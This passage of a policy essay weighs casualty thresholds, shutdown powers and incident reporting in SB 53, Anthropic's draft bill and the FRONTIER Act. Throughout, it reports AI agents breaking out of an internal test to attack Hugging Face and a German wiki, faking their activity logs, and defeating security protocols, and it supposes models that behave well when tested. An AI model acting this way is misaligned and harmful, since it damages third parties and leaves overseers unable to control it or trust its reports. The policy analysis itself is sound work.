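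Mowshowitz argues that the thresholds were always a compromise between people worried about AI, who wanted them lower, and the industry, which wanted them higher. Opponents of lower thresholds could once point to alarming hypotheticals about what the law might cover, but he says real cases now show that the thresholds are too high. His example is the Hugging Face breach, which fell far below them even though any reasonable person would accept that OpenAI should have had to report it.

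This is a good argument against SB 53's reporting rules but a weaker one against Anthropic's draft, whose containment clause seems to cover such a breach. Whether a court should also have been able to shut down OpenAI's agents is a separate question. Mowshowitz thinks the government should be able to take down a model first and argue about it afterwards, because some mistakes with advanced AI can't be undone, which would be true whether or not the breach had happened.

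Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, is more favourable, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and crediting Anthropic with proposing more than other leading developers have. He likes its requirement that evaluators work on a continuing basis, and thinks the draft gives them better access to information than a rival bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act. But he considers it weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns, and thinks new bills should go further because political support for AI safety has grown since July.

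Bullock also criticises the draft for not requiring evaluators to have a government licence. Developers would choose and pay their own evaluators, so evaluators would have a reason to compete by being cheap and undemanding. This could weaken the stopping power before any judge was involved, since the department may depend on an evaluator's notice to learn that a model is dangerous.

Cimino replied to the critics in a statement that Mowshowitz reprints. He made three points about the threshold:

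- Anthropic took it directly from California law.
- It does not remove companies' liability or restrict the government's other tools.
- It is "still probably time to re-evaluate thresholds".

The figure comes from California, where legislators chose it for planning and reporting, and that doesn't justify using it as a condition for stopping a model. Liability remains, but a company can't pay compensation for the very largest disasters. The claim about other tools is hard to reconcile with the reported ban on suspensions by other agencies. Cimino says export controls and other national security powers would survive, so the final wording would need to make clear which suspensions the ban covers.

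Cimino also compares the proposed court orders to those available for urgent workplace and chemical dangers. Mowshowitz answers that these are ordinary dangers, and that even for workplaces the government can get a temporary order without first notifying the employer. The comparison also fits poorly with the figure of 50, because a danger to a single worker can count as imminent under the Occupational Safety and Health Act if it could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm.

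### The FRONTIER Act's stopping power

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four cosponsors on 23 July 2026, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion but grants a much stronger power.

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | more than 50 people or $1 billion | the same |
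| Who can stop a model | a federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | the Secretary of Commerce |
| When a court considers the evidence | before the model has to stop | after the Secretary issues a final order |
| Deadline for an evaluator to notify Commerce | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Other federal routes | none, though Cimino says export controls remain | none for an imminent catastrophic risk, even for the President |
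| An escape that hurts nobody | reportable if the model reaches outside systems | reportable as loss of control |

The Secretary would first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it, and in an emergency the Secretary could skip the usual notice and opportunity to fix the problem. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing before the Secretary or an appointed officer, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. A provisional order could last at most 45 days.

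To keep the model stopped for longer, the Secretary would need to issue a final order with written findings. The order would last up to 90 days and could be renewed on new findings. The developer could then go to court, which could overturn the order if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. A company that disobeyed an order could face a penalty of $10 million a day.

The bill's definition of imminence may matter more than the procedure. It defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. Read literally, this covers any material risk that exists today, even if the disaster is years away. The Secretary could then act on a precursor, since an escape that hurt nobody might be good evidence that the same agents pose a material risk of something much worse.

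A court might reject this reading because it makes the word "imminent" nearly redundant. But if the reading is right, the FRONTIER Act allows action on precursors with the same casualty figure as Anthropic's draft. Someone who wants the government to be able to stop a model earlier should therefore care more about the definition of imminence than about whether the figure is 50 or 20.

The FRONTIER Act would also prevent states from imposing their own duties on developers in frontier-risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Either bill would probably override the wider incident reporting that California officials proposed in November. Anthropic's framework said Congress should override state rules only if the federal rules met or exceeded its own strongest measures. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, argues that the company's own draft fails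 this test.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have drafted another bill on catastrophic AI risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. On 5 November, Baker Botts still described Anthropic's text as an early, private draft. Cimino has promised changes to the draft's provisions on state law, and said the company was working on stricter reporting rules and requirements for evaluators.

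### The cost of acting on thin evidence

The federal government has stopped a leading model once, without either bill. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reportedly giving it as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same things, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed. Fable 5 came back after 19 days.

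Officials may have had better evidence than they published, but they disclosed no specific threat, so outsiders could not judge it. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) argues that even a justified decision should not have relied on powers designed for other purposes or denied the company due process. There was also reason to worry about motives, since the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March and the two were litigating over the label. Bullock grants that someone who takes safety seriously might prefer a weaker shutdown power if they did not trust the executive branch to use it responsibly.

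Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping this power weak. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* relays a report from unnamed sources that the company objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power in the Senate bill. That interest is a reason to examine the company's argument carefully, but the Fable 5 episode shows that the argument is more than an excuse.

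The FRONTIER Act would have improved on that episode by requiring the Secretary to state a basis for the order, tell Congress within three days and offer a hearing. But a provisional order could have lasted more than twice as long as the Fable 5 suspension before any court considered the evidence. If the Secretary had let it lapse without issuing a final order, a court could have reviewed it only on a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional.

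Suppose that shutting down a popular model costs its users and developer $100 million a day. At $10 million per life, preventing 51 deaths is worth $510 million, so a shutdown of more than about five days would cost more than it saved, even if the deaths were otherwise certain. If the only benefit counted is the deaths prevented, 50 casualties is not obviously too high a threshold for shutting down a whole model.

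By contrast, the strategic argument supports a 19-day shutdown, costing $1.9 billion on the same assumptions, to remove a 1 in 42 million chance of killing all 8 billion people. Nobody can measure a chance that small, and an official could cite almost any odd behaviour as evidence of it. Applied this way, the argument would justify stopping nearly any advanced model at any time.

Most precursors would also be poor reasons to shut down a model. If a few AI incidents account for most of the risk, as a few precursors do at American nuclear plants, a government that shut down a model after every incident would usually cause major disruption while removing very little danger. This policy would also give companies a strong incentive to hide the next incident.

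Either rule therefore has a serious drawback. If the government can act only when 50 casualties are imminent, it can't act on a precursor, which may be its last good opportunity to act. Letting it act much earlier gives officials a large power that they will often use mistakenly and may sometimes use against a company they dislike.

A narrower order reduces both drawbacks. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary restrict particular uses or users, or require particular safeguards, without stopping the whole model. After the Hugging Face breach, such an order might have barred OpenAI from running hacking tests with the usual filters off until it had secured its test environment. The public would have lost almost nothing, so fairly weak evidence could have justified the order.

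But the Act requires the same finding of imminent catastrophic risk for a narrow restriction as for a total shutdown. Legislators could set a lower bar for short, limited orders, and could let an escape or a missing safety evaluation justify one without an estimate of casualties. Officials would still need to know which activity to restrict, and an order confined to hacking tests would do little about a model that behaved well in the tests but pursued its own aims elsewhere.

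## Whether handling smaller events builds oversight in time

Officials with the power to restrict dangerous activities still have to identify them quickly. The fourth premise of the strategic argument is that governments and companies will learn to do this by dealing with smaller AI disasters before the largest one occurs. There are good historical examples of such learning, but in most of them people had done much of the work before the disaster.

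### What oversight consists of

Suppose an AI agent copies itself to a server in another country. The company needs to know whom to call. Whoever answers needs to understand what the copied model can do and have access to the company's logs and the model itself. If the company's account seems incomplete, someone needs the legal power to demand documents and question employees. It also helps a great deal if these people have handled a similar event before.

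A legislature can create a reporting channel and legal powers in a single bill. Recruiting staff takes longer, especially when AI companies pay much better. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, a paper on AI reporting systems, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues note that the US AI Safety Institute, then the federal government's main technical body for AI, had a budget of $10 million in 2024. By comparison, Amazon invested $4 billion in Anthropic, a single developer. Experience is even harder to acquire, because staff need actual incidents to practise on.

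### Three disasters and what followed

In 1937, an American company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, under the name Elixir Sulfanilamide. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company had checked the product's flavour but not its safety, which the law did not require it to test. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had legal grounds to seize the product only because its name was misleading: "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not.

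In June 1938, Congress passed a law that required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. Legislators had been arguing over a drug bill since 1933, and the poisonings won it enough votes to pass.

The best evidence for the fourth premise came 22 years later. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative, in the United States. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, used the 1938 law to keep asking for better evidence that the drug was safe. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but very few of them were American. A law passed after about 100 deaths had helped prevent a far larger disaster. But the FDA had had two decades to build its staff and confidence, and thalidomide was the same kind of problem as the elixir, an unsafe drug that a company wanted to sell.

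On 28 March 1979, a cooling fault and operator mistakes led to a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Nobody was killed and very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left their homes. Afterwards, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission changed its rules on operator training and emergency planning, and began the precursor program that ranks events by how close they came to core damage. That December, the nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and compare their performance. Companies cooperated partly because they had seen that an accident at one plant could damage them all.

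None of this prevented the Chernobyl disaster in the Soviet Union seven years later. Nuclear companies around the world then copied the American institute's methods in a new international association. This kind of learning is valuable when people survive to prevent the next disaster, which they would not after an extinction.

In the few years after Three Mile Island, companies cancelled many planned reactors, though rising costs and weak demand had already put some of them in doubt. The new rules also made plants more expensive. Where utilities burned coal instead, air pollution probably killed more people than the accident did. So an event with no casualties can lead to both better oversight and an overreaction.

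The Ebola epidemic in West Africa killed more than 11,000 people between 2014 and 2016, but governments learned little from it. The World Health Organization (WHO) was slow to declare an emergency, and experts called for better preparation and coordination. The WHO reorganised its emergency work, but governments made no new binding agreement, and most were badly prepared for Covid-19. Nearly all the deaths were in three poor countries, which probably made it easier for richer ones to lose interest.

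Governments do not learn from disasters in proportion to the number of deaths. Ebola killed far more people than the elixir or Three Mile Island, but it did not lead to correspondingly greater change. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied "focusing events", which are sudden, rare events that cause harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. He found that such events have more effect where an organised group of experts and campaigners is ready to use them. The elixir fits this well, since reformers had already spent four years on their bill. Birkland later warned that a new law after a disaster does not prove that anyone has learned from it, because legislators may simply pass whatever proposal was available.

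*Policy Shock* (2017), a volume edited by Edward Balleisen, Lori Bennear, Kimberly Krawiec and Jonathan Wiener, compares the responses to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. It finds that some crises led to useful reform, others to hasty or symbolic rules, and others to very little change, depending on how people explained the crisis and which institutions already existed. The volume also compares two ways of investigating a disaster, a temporary commission and a permanent safety board. A temporary commission can do excellent work, but it disbands afterwards. Investigators at a permanent board, such as the one that examines American plane crashes, work on many small accidents, so they have recent experience when a large one happens.

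### When a warning leads to an international agreement

American law alone may not prevent an extinction-scale AI disaster, because a dangerous model could come from a developer in another country. Past crises suggest that a warning is more likely to lead to an international agreement if five conditions already hold. The table's comparison with AI is a rough judgement.

| Condition | Chernobyl, 1986 | AI incidents of 2026 |
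|---|---|---|
| A trusted international body with technical experts | the International Atomic Energy Agency | no equivalent for AI |
| Clear evidence of the cause | fallout from a single known reactor | clear for Hugging Face within a week, but not for the German wiki until September |
| Harm that crosses borders | contamination across much of Europe | American agents on a German website, with little damage |
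| Governments with similar interests | Soviet openness, and pressure from the neighbours | weak, with the United States competing against China |
| A solution ready to adopt | experts able to draft treaties quickly | several rival bills, and no agreed standard |

Within five months of the Chernobyl accident, governments agreed on two binding treaties, one on warning other countries about nuclear accidents and the other on helping countries that have them. The Soviet Union already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency, so governments didn't have to create a new forum that both sides in the Cold War would accept. The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same maximum severity rating but led only to a non-binding plan.

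The regulation of ozone-depleting chemicals is a slower example. Scientists proposed in 1974 that certain industrial chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, and manufacturers resisted regulation for a decade. When researchers found a hole over Antarctica in 1985, the United Nations already had a framework for negotiations, and DuPont, the largest manufacturer, had substitutes to sell. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. By contrast, negotiators took more than three years to write the pandemic agreement that followed Covid-19. That agreement has no direct means of enforcement and does not include the United States.

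These are a few famous cases, and the conditions overlap. In hindsight, it is usually possible to find signs that governments were ready for a treaty. Still, the cases suggest that a warning mostly speeds up work already under way. If so, the fourth premise is partly wrong about the order, because some form of oversight must exist before a small disaster can improve it.

### Whether a disaster is needed at all

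Some people who fear extinction from AI openly hope for a warning shot, because they think governments will do nothing without one. Others replied in 2026 that no disaster is needed and nobody should hope for one. Public concern had been growing for years without any mass deaths, and it grew very fast in 2026. These critics think the main obstacle is that most people have not paid attention or do not understand the danger, and campaigners can work on that without waiting for a disaster.

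They also argue that the usual historical comparisons are misleading. Politicians could wait for a disaster before regulating drugs or reactors because their lives were not at stake. An AI that killed everyone would kill the politicians too, so once they understood this, they should treat it like a threat of war. Governments recognised the power of nuclear weapons, for example, before anyone had exploded one.

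The nuclear example offers limited reassurance, because governments that recognised the power of the bomb hurried to build it. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted nuclear disarmament but could not agree on the details. Leaders who come to believe that AI is immensely powerful might likewise race to develop it. People also probably don't act on a danger just because the argument for it is sound. Many need something vivid, though a realistic film or a harmless but alarming escape by an AI might be enough.

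If oversight can develop without a disaster, there is less reason to design a law around casualties. Officials could learn from escapes and other near misses that hurt nobody, and such events could also raise public concern.

### What SB 53 gave California's oversight office

Supporters of SB 53 see it partly as a way of gathering evidence. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, describe it as a lighter successor to the vetoed SB 1047. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that governments may be stuck with bad rules if they regulate AI too early, but that waiting leaves the public exposed. On this reasoning, a law that makes companies disclose what they know should help legislators write better rules later.

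The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives the Office of Emergency Services a modest role in oversight. The office must receive incident reports and risk summaries, review the incident reports that developers send, and summarise them once a year. It does not have to review incident reports from the public, and it may pass reports on to other parts of government.

SB 53 gives the office no power to inspect a company, demand its documents or order it to fix anything, and the bill appropriated no money. A company that learns more after filing its first report "may" file an amended one but does not have to. If OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach in July and found the faked activity logs in August, SB 53 would not have required it to tell the office about the faked logs.

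The office has at least built the reporting channel. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to an online portal where developers and members of the public can submit reports. SC Media's *California launches AI cybersecurity initiative amid growing threats* (2026) reports that the Integration Center also houses a programme, announced in August 2026, that uses AI to find weaknesses in the state's computer networks and respond to attacks. That experience should help the office when an AI agent breaks into a computer system, but will be less useful for judging whether a model is deceiving its developer.

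The first two AI advisers placed in state government by the California Council on Science and Technology (CCST) started in June, five months after SB 53 took effect. One works at the Office of Emergency Services and the other at the Department of Technology. The emergency office's adviser, Michael Chen, previously worked at METR, and his subjects include critical safety incidents and sabotage by AI agents (CCST 2026). He had been there for only a few weeks when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

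People with this expertise are scarce, and companies want them too. Chen and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar both contributed to *Trust but Verify*, and Dean Ball was an adviser on it. Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, and Ball has since joined OpenAI. Some movement between government and industry is healthy, but a small office could lose much of what it had learned from an incident if one person left.

### The reporting system that experts recommended

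California's reporting rules grew out of advice from a group that Newsom had asked for help after vetoing SB 1047. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended adverse-event reporting, which drug and device regulators use to learn about harm from products already in use. They thought it would show regulators which dangers existing laws covered and where new powers might be needed.

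The drug model has a weakness here, because it is designed to detect harm after a product reaches the public. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a system that began only when a model went on sale would have missed the breach. SB 53 is better because its reporting duty also applies to internal use, but its harm requirement still excluded this breach.

Bommasani and colleagues also recommended that legislators start from what they want a threshold to achieve and make it possible to change later, including by replacing what it measures if that turns out to be the wrong thing. The yearly review under SB 53 follows this advice for the definitions of covered models and companies, but it leaves out the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents, which failed in 2026.

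Gailmard and colleagues suggest two tiers of reporting, mandatory for narrowly defined severe events and voluntary for milder ones. They worry that a broad or ambiguous duty would bring in too many poor reports for anyone to use, or discourage companies from cooperating. On this view, California was right to keep the mandatory tier narrow, and it needs a good voluntary tier for near misses.

The public connected the German wiki with OpenAI only after a news agency's report, which is a reason to doubt that a voluntary reporting tier would be enough. Companies might report more if the state promised confidentiality and did not punish honest mistakes, but they are least likely to volunteer the most embarrassing near misses, which are often the most informative. The state could also require companies to report any escape that reaches someone else's computers, because that category is narrow enough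 not to overwhelm the office with reports.

### Auditors and verifiers

In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws that could give the state much better access to AI companies. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), SB 813 creates a framework for "independent verification organizations" that can assess models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

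These laws build a different kind of capacity than incident reporting does, because auditors can examine a model every few months whether or not it has hurt anyone. Over a few years, good auditors might see hundreds of weak safeguards and suspicious test results, even without a disaster. This is the most practical way to gain experience if the first serious AI disaster might be too severe to recover from.

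The laws appear to leave much of the decision to the companies. Later in September, Newsom issued an executive order telling officials to speed up both laws. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), he also told them to consider requiring companies to have a verification organisation on site and their safety frameworks independently verified. The recommendations that followed in November would make outside testing compulsory throughout a model's training, development and use. UA.News reports that verifiers would have to give the state their unredacted findings.

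The main difficulty is keeping auditors independent. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, because they want to be invited back. The November recommendations include licences that the state could revoke, and CalMatters reports that officials might assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire their own. That would help, but an auditor who hopes to work for the company one day would still have a reason to be lenient.

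A second risk is that only the auditors learn. If outside organisations do all the technical work, officials may be unable to judge even a full report. The state would need a few staff who had tested models themselves.

### What moved California in 2026

California's response to the incidents of 2026 is the closest thing to a direct test of the fourth premise. Within four months of Hugging Face disclosing the attack, state officials had recommended mandatory audits, wider incident reporting and a power to shut down models, even though nobody had died. Smaller events led to plans for stronger oversight, as the premise predicts.

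But hardly any of this depended on SB 53's severity threshold of 50. Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed the breach voluntarily, and the Office of Emergency Services decided it was not reportable. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) mentions apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI, and agents that defeated their developers' security protocols. CalMatters also reports growing public alarm, including over an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September with a warning that AI could "kill all humans". If the threshold had been 5,000, these events would probably have happened in much the same way.

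The law may have helped indirectly. Because it existed, legislators could summon an official in August and ask why such a serious incident did not count, and the executive order had an existing definition to fix. Officials also had earlier proposals to draw on. SB 1047 had included outside auditing and an emergency shutdown, so Newsom was asking officials to reconsider ideas he had rejected two years earlier. The drug bill that Congress passed after the elixir poisonings likewise drew on earlier proposals.

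Politics also gave Newsom a reason to act on the warning and President Trump a reason to dismiss it. Many people expect Newsom to run for president, and he presented the recommendations as a contrast with Trump, who opposes new rules. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attacks the week the recommendations came out. Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put full incident reporting and a shutdown power into law.

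Voluntary disclosure and public alarm are an unreliable basis for oversight, however. Hugging Face had its own reasons to announce that someone had attacked it, and the attack was too strange for the press to ignore. If an agent quietly copied files from a developer's own network, there would be no outside victim to report it. The fiftieth escape may also get much less attention than the first, even if it is more dangerous.

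### The wrong kind of practice

Handling incidents may build the wrong kind of skill. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) distinguish building codes, which stop fires from starting or spreading, from fire escapes, which limit deaths once a building is burning. They focus mainly on the AI equivalent of building codes, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities and deciding in advance what safeguards each ability requires.

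For preventing extinction, safety rules set in advance, like building codes, matter much more than emergency response. An office that had handled 20 AI cyberattacks might be excellent at warning hospitals and restoring computers but not know how to tell whether a new model was safe to train. Its success could be harmful if it made officials overconfident, as BP's good record on personal injuries did before the explosion at Texas City.

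How much handling smaller events builds oversight depends on what officials do after each one. If they only restore the damaged computers, they learn emergency response. They also learn about prevention if they ask how the agent got out, what the company's tests had missed and which safeguards might have failed next. The American nuclear regulator asks such questions about events in which nobody was hurt, but it can demand answers, which California's office cannot do under SB 53.

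Speed is the more worrying problem. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and the emergency office's first AI adviser started about nine months later. If legislators passed a stronger law in January 2027 and the state again took nine months to put its first specialist to work under it, that person would start in October 2027, 15 months after the Hugging Face breach. That would be quick by the standards of drug or nuclear regulation, but much too slow if AI systems went from breaking into websites to being able to overpower humanity in a year.

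Someone who expects such rapid progress should not rely on learning from incidents, but incidents are still useful. An office that never handles a real case struggles to recruit good people, find the gaps in its powers or know which company engineer to call. The Hugging Face breach revealed several gaps in SB 53 that legislators had missed or accepted when they wrote it. Officials could also rehearse with developers, for example by pretending that a model had copied itself abroad and timing the search for the copy. Rehearsals don't depend on anyone getting hurt, though people tend to rehearse emergencies they have already imagined.

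The best partial solution is to give the office regular work on smaller events. Chinese guidance on emergencies at AI services, which Zhang and colleagues describe, sets four levels of severity and covers events such as tampering with a model. A threshold of 50 casualties could mark the top level of a similar American system, with lighter duties at lower levels.

California's November recommendations would require the Office of Emergency Services to investigate after every emergency shutdown, identify the lessons and update its safety guidance. Shutdowns should be rare, so the office's first full investigation might follow the worst AI emergency in the state's history. If legislators also required an investigation when an agent escaped and hurt nobody, the staff could learn on cases where their mistakes would do little harm.

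## The mission creep objection

An office that investigates harmless escapes has a much bigger job than one that waits for mass casualties, and critics expect such a job to keep growing. They call this mission creep, the spread of a law or an agency beyond the purpose for which it was made. Critics of California's AI bills have made three different claims under that name:

- courts or officials will stretch the words of the law;
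- a new agency will look for more things to regulate;
- legislators will keep lowering the bar.

Careful drafting can do a lot about the first two but little about the third, because a later legislature can amend the statute.

### The governor and the misleading picture

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, dealt with "critical harms". In a discussion of Zvi Mowshowitz's guide to the bill, one critic imagined how a governor might abuse it. Newsom sees a misleading political picture on X, made with the chatbot Grok, and tells the attorney general to shut Grok down. The attorney general reminds him that SB 1047 covers only catastrophic harm. "What could be more catastrophic!" the governor replies, since the future of the nation is at stake. The critic thought the governor would obviously win the argument.

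Under the bill's final text, the governor would have needed all of the following:

1. The attorney general agrees to sue, and a judge agrees with the attorney general.
2. Grok cost more than $100 million to train. (The critic assumed that the next version would.)
3. The case concerns a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.
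4. Grok would cause that harm or materially enable it, with more than information people could easily find elsewhere.
5. The company has broken one of its duties under the bill, most obviously the duty to take reasonable care against such harms.

The governor's case looks hopeless at the third step, but the bill was also vaguest there. Its list of critical harms ended with "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity, and the critic thought a friendly court could fit almost anything into that phrase. A judge would have been very unlikely to find a misleading picture comparable to mass casualties, though deciding what is "comparable" takes more judgement than applying a numerical threshold.

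SB 53 has no such phrase. The same governor would have to show that the picture might contribute to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage through a weapon, an attack or crime that a model commits unsupervised, or a model evading control. Even then he could not shut Grok down, because SB 53 gives nobody that power. He would also have little reason to try, since California has separate laws on deepfakes (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

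A defender of SB 1047 offered to bet that the courts would apply the law as written. The critic proposed a different bet, since he expected most of the effect to come from official guidance. The bill would have created a Board of Frontier Models, and he predicted that the board's advice on best practice would extend to misinformation, leading companies to censor their models without any lawsuit. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* points out that the guidance was not mandatory. A company might still follow it to stay on good terms with the state. The veto means the bet can't be settled, but pressure from official guidance is a more realistic worry than the shutdown of Grok.

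The trade group Chamber of Progress objected to how much a developer would have to foresee. An early version of SB 1047 would have required developers to certify that a model was safe, and the group's *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* criticizes this for covering harm by "any user of any app built using that model". Developers would have had to anticipate every way anyone might misuse their product, and could have faced perjury charges if they were wrong. SB 53 requires no such certification, but "foreseeable" can still be interpreted broadly.

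In the only prominent test of SB 53 so far, California officials read the law narrowly and decided that the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, uses the breach to illustrate how weak the reporting rules are. The breach would have given an office that wanted to expand its role a very good excuse to do so. But this is only one decision, by an office with little money or power to act on a report, and an ambitious attorney general might read the same words differently.

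### The environmental law that grew

OpenAI warned California's legislators in 2025 that they might be creating the "CEQA of AI innovation" (Albergotti, 2025, *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*). The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA), which Governor Ronald Reagan signed in 1970, requires public agencies to study the environmental effects of a project before they go ahead with it.

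The original act referred to projects that agencies "carry out", which suggests public works such as roads and dams, but it did not define "project". Two years later, a group of property owners called Friends of Mammoth sued over a private company's plan to build condominiums and shops in the ski resort of Mammoth Lakes. The California Supreme Court ruled in *Friends of Mammoth* (1972) that a private building was also a project if it needed a government permit. Nearly every large building needs one, so a law that seemed to concern the government's own works now applied to most major construction in the state.

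The law kept expanding in ways that the legislators who passed it probably never imagined. In 2023 an appeals court held that the University of California should have studied the noise of student parties before building student housing in Berkeley. Legislators reversed that rule within months, and in 2025 they exempted much new urban housing from the law. Albergotti describes the state as trying to dig itself out of a hole. Legislators can reverse mission creep, but here they took more than 50 years to make the largest correction.

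OpenAI's comparison of SB 53 to CEQA has merit, because CEQA was also largely a disclosure law. CEQA became so powerful because opponents of a building could delay it by arguing in court that its environmental study was inadequate. SB 53 lacks that mechanism. According to the California Legislature, the attorney general enforces its civil penalty. Residents can't use the law to delay a data centre by complaining that an AI company's safety plan is incomplete. SB 53 also defines catastrophe with numerical thresholds and a list, while CEQA relied on an undefined word.

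But SB 53 also leaves words undefined, including "material" and "loss of control". If a court read them broadly today, developers would face longer plans, more reports and perhaps a fine. California's November 2026 recommendations would give officials much more power under similar wording. UA.News reports that officials could halt a model immediately if they had strong evidence that a catastrophe was about to happen, or that there was "a serious risk of loss of human control". The second ground apparently requires no casualty estimate, and under a broad reading officials could shut down a product used by millions of people.

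The recommendations include limits. Developers could challenge an order and ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and withdraw the order once the danger had passed. These are sensible protections against officials stretching the law, but a model shut down by an order would stay off while the court decided whether they had done so.

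### Agencies that look for work

The economist Tyler Cowen and Dean Ball, then a policy researcher at George Mason University, warned that any regulator SB 1047 created would go looking for things to regulate. In *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball objects to all laws that regulate AI models instead of what people do with them. He is concerned with how such laws develop over time.

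An agency that regulates AI models could plausibly expand its reach more than a bank regulator would. The subject of banking limits what bank regulators can reasonably claim to control. But people use general-purpose models for medicine, hiring, school essays and political advertising, so an agency with authority over the models may have a reason to take an interest in all of these. A law against fraud, by contrast, covers only fraud, whether or not the fraudster used AI.

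Critics had a particular agency in mind, the Frontier Model Division. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), earlier drafts of SB 1047 would have let it issue guidance, receive developers' certifications and promote oversight of models. From the New World, a newsletter that campaigned against the bill, predicted that the division's "unelected bureaucrats" would be able to "change regulatory standards at will". Anthropic also asked legislators to remove the division, and they did before the vote, leaving only the board.

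SB 53 does more to address the critics' concern. It created no new AI regulator, and reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, an existing agency that also handles earthquakes and wildfires. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists almost no rulemaking powers for that office. It can designate federal rules that meet certain conditions, but it can't change the definition of a catastrophe or require smaller companies to report. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general update the definition of a covered developer, but adding developers well behind the frontier, however dangerous they seemed, would still have required another law.

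The history of the November recommendations gives the critics some support. The Office of Emergency Services, as the Governor of California notes, advised on proposals that would give it more work and authority. But it had not sought that role, since Newsom had ordered the review.

One recommendation could create a lasting financial interest in expanding audits. Developers would have to pay independent auditors, and CalMatters reports that a surcharge on the auditors' fees would help fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service. Both the auditors and CalCompute would therefore get more money whenever legislators required another test. This would make it harder to abolish an audit that had stopped being useful, though it doesn't make the audits a bad idea.

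An agency needs staff, money and powers to investigate an escaped AI agent, and those same resources make mission creep possible. Anyone who wants oversight in place before the largest disaster therefore has to accept some risk that the agency will grow in the wrong direction.

### From 100 casualties to 50

The third claim is the easiest to test, because the drafts are public. When the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed SB 53 on 16 July 2025, the bill defined a catastrophe as more than 100 people dead or seriously injured. By the committee's next analysis, on 11 September, the figure was 50. This change looks like mission creep only when it is read apart from the rest of the text.

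| | July 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties in a catastrophe | more than 100 | more than 50 |
| What counts as one event | a single incident, scheme or course of conduct | a single incident |
| Cyberattacks | any that the model conducts or assists | only those without meaningful human oversight |
| Theft of model weights | reportable even if harmless | reportable only after death or injury |
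| Loss of control | reportable after injury or financial damage | reportable only after death or injury |
| Deceiving the developer | reportable | reportable only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Risks from internal use | assessments published | confidential summaries sent to the state |

The September wording halved the casualty threshold but narrowed nearly everything else. Suppose a gang used a model to help extort money from 30 hospitals, at a total cost of $1.2 billion. Under the July wording, this might have been a single catastrophe. Under the September wording, it would probably be 30 separate incidents, each far too small to qualify as a catastrophe, and if the gang supervised the model closely, they would not count at all.

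The Hugging Face breach is an even better example, because the July draft would probably have covered it even though its casualty threshold was twice as high. OpenAI had lost control of agents that did some financial damage to another company, and the July draft set no minimum for that damage. The agents had also faked their logs, and the draft did not require such deception to increase the risk of a catastrophe.

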